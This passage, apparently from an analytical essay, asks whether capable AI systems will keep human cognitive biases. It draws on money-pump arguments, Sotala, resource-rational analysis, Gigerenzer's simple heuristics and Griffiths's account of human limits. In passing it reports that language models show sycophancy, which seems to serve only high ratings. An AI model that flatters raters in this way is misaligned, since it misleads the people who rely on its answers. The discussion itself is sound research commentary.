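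The objection has limits. In the comments, a critic gave a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps has no strict cycles in its preferences, and Thornley agreed. The pump for A, B and C therefore still counts against cyclic preferences, but the further step to expected utility fails. Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which a chatbot cannot do across conversations if it starts each one afresh.

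Gaps in preferences leave room for framing effects. A health minister may value both the certainty of saving 200 people and the chance of saving all 600, without a settled preference between the two programmes. A phrase such as "will die" could then determine the choice. The minister would not be acting against any preference and, by following Thornley's policy, could not lose money through a series of swaps. An AI system with the same gap could keep giving different advice depending on how people worded the question, and it would not need to stop in order to avoid exploitation.

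Mazeika and colleagues found very few preference cycles in the largest models, which is consistent with the money-pump argument. But they combined the answers from the two orders of each question, which could make a preferential gap look like indifference.

### Minds without human handicaps

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala asks what a machine could do better than a person. He lists faster hardware, the ability to modify itself, better co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps, by which he means three sources of bias.

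The first source of bias is limited computation together with assumptions that no longer hold. When a question is hard, people tend to answer an easier one instead. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may go by its past growth without considering why growth might slow. A digital mind might be able to edit this shortcut or check its answers automatically. The second source is the habit of treating every mind as if it were human, which makes people bad at predicting machines. The third is socially motivated reasoning. Sotala thinks a mind without it could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories.

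Sotala argues that an upload, a copy of a human mind running on a computer, would start with human biases and have to remove them, while an AGI built from scratch "might never have the biases in the first place". Today's language models fall between the two because they are not copies of a brain but may keep the "echoes" of human reasoning that Herd expected.

Sotala cites 1998 work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West as evidence that limited computation causes some biases. In that work, more intelligent people were less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. But in seven studies published in 2008, Stanovich and West reported that many other biases were almost unrelated to cognitive ability, including anchoring, framing, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the sunk-cost effect. If machines resemble people in this respect, greater intelligence might leave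 the best-known biases in place.

Sotala also warns that many of the advantages depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks that no compact theory explains, improving it could be slow. Current networks are hard to edit. In *CogBias*, steering a network away from a bias worked no better than pushing its activations in a random direction.

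### When correcting a bias costs too much

Omohundro's self-improving system would remove an irrationality only if doing so was not too expensive. Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder build this condition into the definition of rationality. Under their resource-rational analysis, which they set out fully in 2020, the best way to think is the one that maximises

expected value of the decision − cost of the computation.

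Someone who thinks in the best way by this standard may still make systematic errors, because correcting them would cost more than it gained.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues propose that anchoring occurs because people start from a number they have to hand and adjust it step by step towards a better estimate. The first steps remove a lot of error and later ones less, but every step takes time, so it makes sense to stop before reaching the best estimate.

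A simple example shows how this works. Suppose the loss from an error is the square of its distance from the truth, and each adjustment of one unit has a fixed cost. An adjustment that starts d units away reduces the loss by

d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1.

The agent keeps adjusting as long as this saving exceeds the cost. The table shows the results for an anchor 10 units from the truth.

| Cost per adjustment | Adjustments made | Distance still left | Loss plus cost | Loss plus cost if it adjusted fully |
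|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 9 + 35 = 44 | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |

If each adjustment carries a penalty of 5, the agent moves from 4 units away to 3, because that saves 7. It stops there because the next adjustment would save only 5, which equals the penalty. With a penalty of 2, it stops one unit short, because the last adjustment would save only 1. If the penalty is below 1, the agent adjusts all the way and the bias disappears.

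Raising the penalty for errors has the same effect as lowering the penalty for computation. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested both in people by charging them separately for time and for mistakes. People adjusted less when the charge for time was higher, and more when the charge for mistakes was higher.

They also explain availability bias. Suppose a gamble wins $10 in 99% of cases and loses $2,000 in the other 1%, so it loses about $10 on average. Someone who judges it by imagining five random outcomes will miss the large loss 95% of the time. Imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur makes them seem too common, but it can prevent an expensive mistake. A machine that could simulate thousands of outcomes would not need this shortcut.

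These examples explain why a rational agent would have biases, but they also imply that cheaper computation should shrink them. For biases to last, computation must remain scarce, which is quite likely on hard problems because the number of possibilities can grow much faster than computing power. To check a set of beliefs for consistency by brute force, a system has to consider every combination of true and false, or about a billion combinations for 30 statements. A computer a million times faster could handle only 50 statements in the same time. Owners may also use cheaper computation to have their systems answer more questions instead of thinking longer about each one.

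A common complaint about this approach is that it can be used to justify almost any error. In the example, stopping 3 units short is optimal for any cost from 5 up to just under 7, and a theorist who sees the error first can always find a cost that fits it. Experiments that set the costs in advance are therefore more convincing than explanations offered afterwards.

A more serious problem for extrapolating to AI is that a language model may show anchoring without facing the trade-off. People who wrote down anchored estimates had reasons to stop adjusting early, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce the estimates even if those reasons don't apply to it. More computation would not remove a bias acquired this way. Kraishan's results fit this possibility, since anchoring did not fall when models reasoned for longer. Researchers could test it by repeating the human experiment on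 models trained with separate penalties for tokens and errors. If the models' anchoring changed with the penalties as people's does, the resource-rational account would apply to them too.

### Simple rules and scarce data

Sotala cites Gigerenzer and his colleague Henry Brighton for the idea that biases can make the best use of limited computation. In their 2009 paper, *Homo Heuristicus*, they make the stronger claim that a simple rule can predict better than a fuller calculation even when computation is unlimited, because the calculation has to estimate more from the same data and can fit noise as if it were a pattern.

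Suppose a restaurant chain opens a new branch and wants to predict its average number of customers per night. Branches typically differ from the chain's average by about 5 customers, and the number at any one branch varies from night to night by about 20. If the manager uses the chain's average as the prediction, the expected squared error is 5² = 25. Using the average of the branch's first four nights instead would give an error of 20² / 4 = 100, which is four times as large. After 100 nights, the branch's own average would have an expected squared error of 20² / 100 = 4, so it would be much more accurate than the chain's average.

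More computation would not make the four nights more informative. Gigerenzer often uses an example from investing, in which Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 elaborate ways of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally, and none did consistently better. They estimated that with 50 assets, the standard method would need about 500 years of monthly data to beat the equal split. A superhuman investor would have no more market history to learn from than anyone else.

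The usual reply is that the simple rule beats only a poor calculation. A good one would combine both sources, giving the chain's average a weight of 80% and the four nights 20%. Its expected squared error would be

1 / (1/25 + 1/100) = 20,

which is lower than the 25 from ignoring the new branch's figures. This requires knowing how much branches and nights vary, and a mistake about either could lose the advantage. When little is known, the simple rule may still be the safer choice.

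Gigerenzer's argument is also easy to extend too far. The chain's average is relevant evidence, so relying on it is a bias only in the statistical sense used by Hägele and colleagues, and doesn't break any norm of reasoning. A capable system may well keep such rules in new situations where it has little data, such as a war or an unfamiliar disease. But having little data is no reason to move an estimate towards a number rolled on a pair of dice, or to judge that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

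### Different limits, different errors

Griffiths argued in a 2020 paper, *Understanding Human Intelligence Through Human Limitations*, that people's limitations shape human intelligence. People live for a few decades, so they have to learn from little experience. They each have one brain and can't add to it, so they break problems into parts and decide what is worth thinking about. They can't copy what they know into another brain, so they depend on language, teaching and culture.

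Machines have different limits from people. A program can play more games of Go than a person could in many lifetimes, its owners can add processors, and they can copy everything it has learned to another machine in minutes. If human biases come from human limits, there is no particular reason to expect the same biases in systems with different limits. Those systems should instead make errors that reflect their own circumstances and the rewards used to train them.

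Some biases already observed in models fit this description. Position bias and o1's preference for probable text serve no obvious human need, and sycophancy seems to serve no goal except getting a high rating.

Copying could make a model's systematic errors matter more. If three doctors judge a case independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time but all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Sotala counts it as an advantage that digital minds could share a skill as soon as one of them had mastered it, but faults would spread just as quickly.

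The best objection to Griffiths's prediction is that language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up habits that come from human limits, such as a short life, without having those limits themselves. That could explain why most biases in Malberg and colleagues' tests ran in the same direction as people's. The prediction should hold better for systems that learn mainly from their own experience. A program that had learned only by playing games or testing designs would have no human errors to copy, so any errors it shared with people would need another explanation.

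Griffiths's argument is also too general to predict which errors will appear, because almost any error that people don't make would fit it. To predict them, one would have to know what a future system's training will reward and what will take a lot of the system's resources, and developers change both from one generation to the next.

### Beliefs, preferences and unscored judgements

The arguments differ most in what they imply for questions without a correct answer.

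| Argument | Belief questions | Preference questions | Judgements nobody can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | The system removes the errors it can detect | Choices come close to expected utility | The system removes inconsistencies if it compares its own answers |
| Money pumps | Probabilities become consistent, though not necessarily accurate | Cycles disappear, but wording can still decide between options with a gap | Biases remain if nobody can profit from them |
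| Freedom from human handicaps | Errors caused by limited computation disappear | No clear prediction | Less reasoning towards socially useful conclusions |
| Costly computation | Errors shrink on easy questions and last on hard ones | Shortcuts remain when little is at stake | Biases remain, since the gain from more thought is hard to measure |
| Scarce data | Simple rules remain in unfamiliar situations | No clear prediction | Simple rules remain, because there is little feedback to improve on them |
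| Different limits | New errors appear where training is misleading | Preferences follow whatever training rewarded | Errors follow the tastes of the raters |

Every argument except the one about scarce data gives some reason to expect progress on belief questions, at least where a system can find out that it was wrong. The case for improvement is much weaker for unscored judgements. It depends on a system that compares its own answers without being rewarded for it, or on one that never learned to please people.

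The arguments from money pumps and from preferential gaps could both be consistent with the same behaviour in a trading test. Researchers could let a system remember its earlier choices and offer it a series of swaps, describing the options alternately as gains and losses. One system might keep the same preference whatever the wording. Another might accept the first swap because of the wording, then refuse any option worse than one it had given up. Neither would lose money by trading in a circle, so only the first swap would show that wording still affected the second system.
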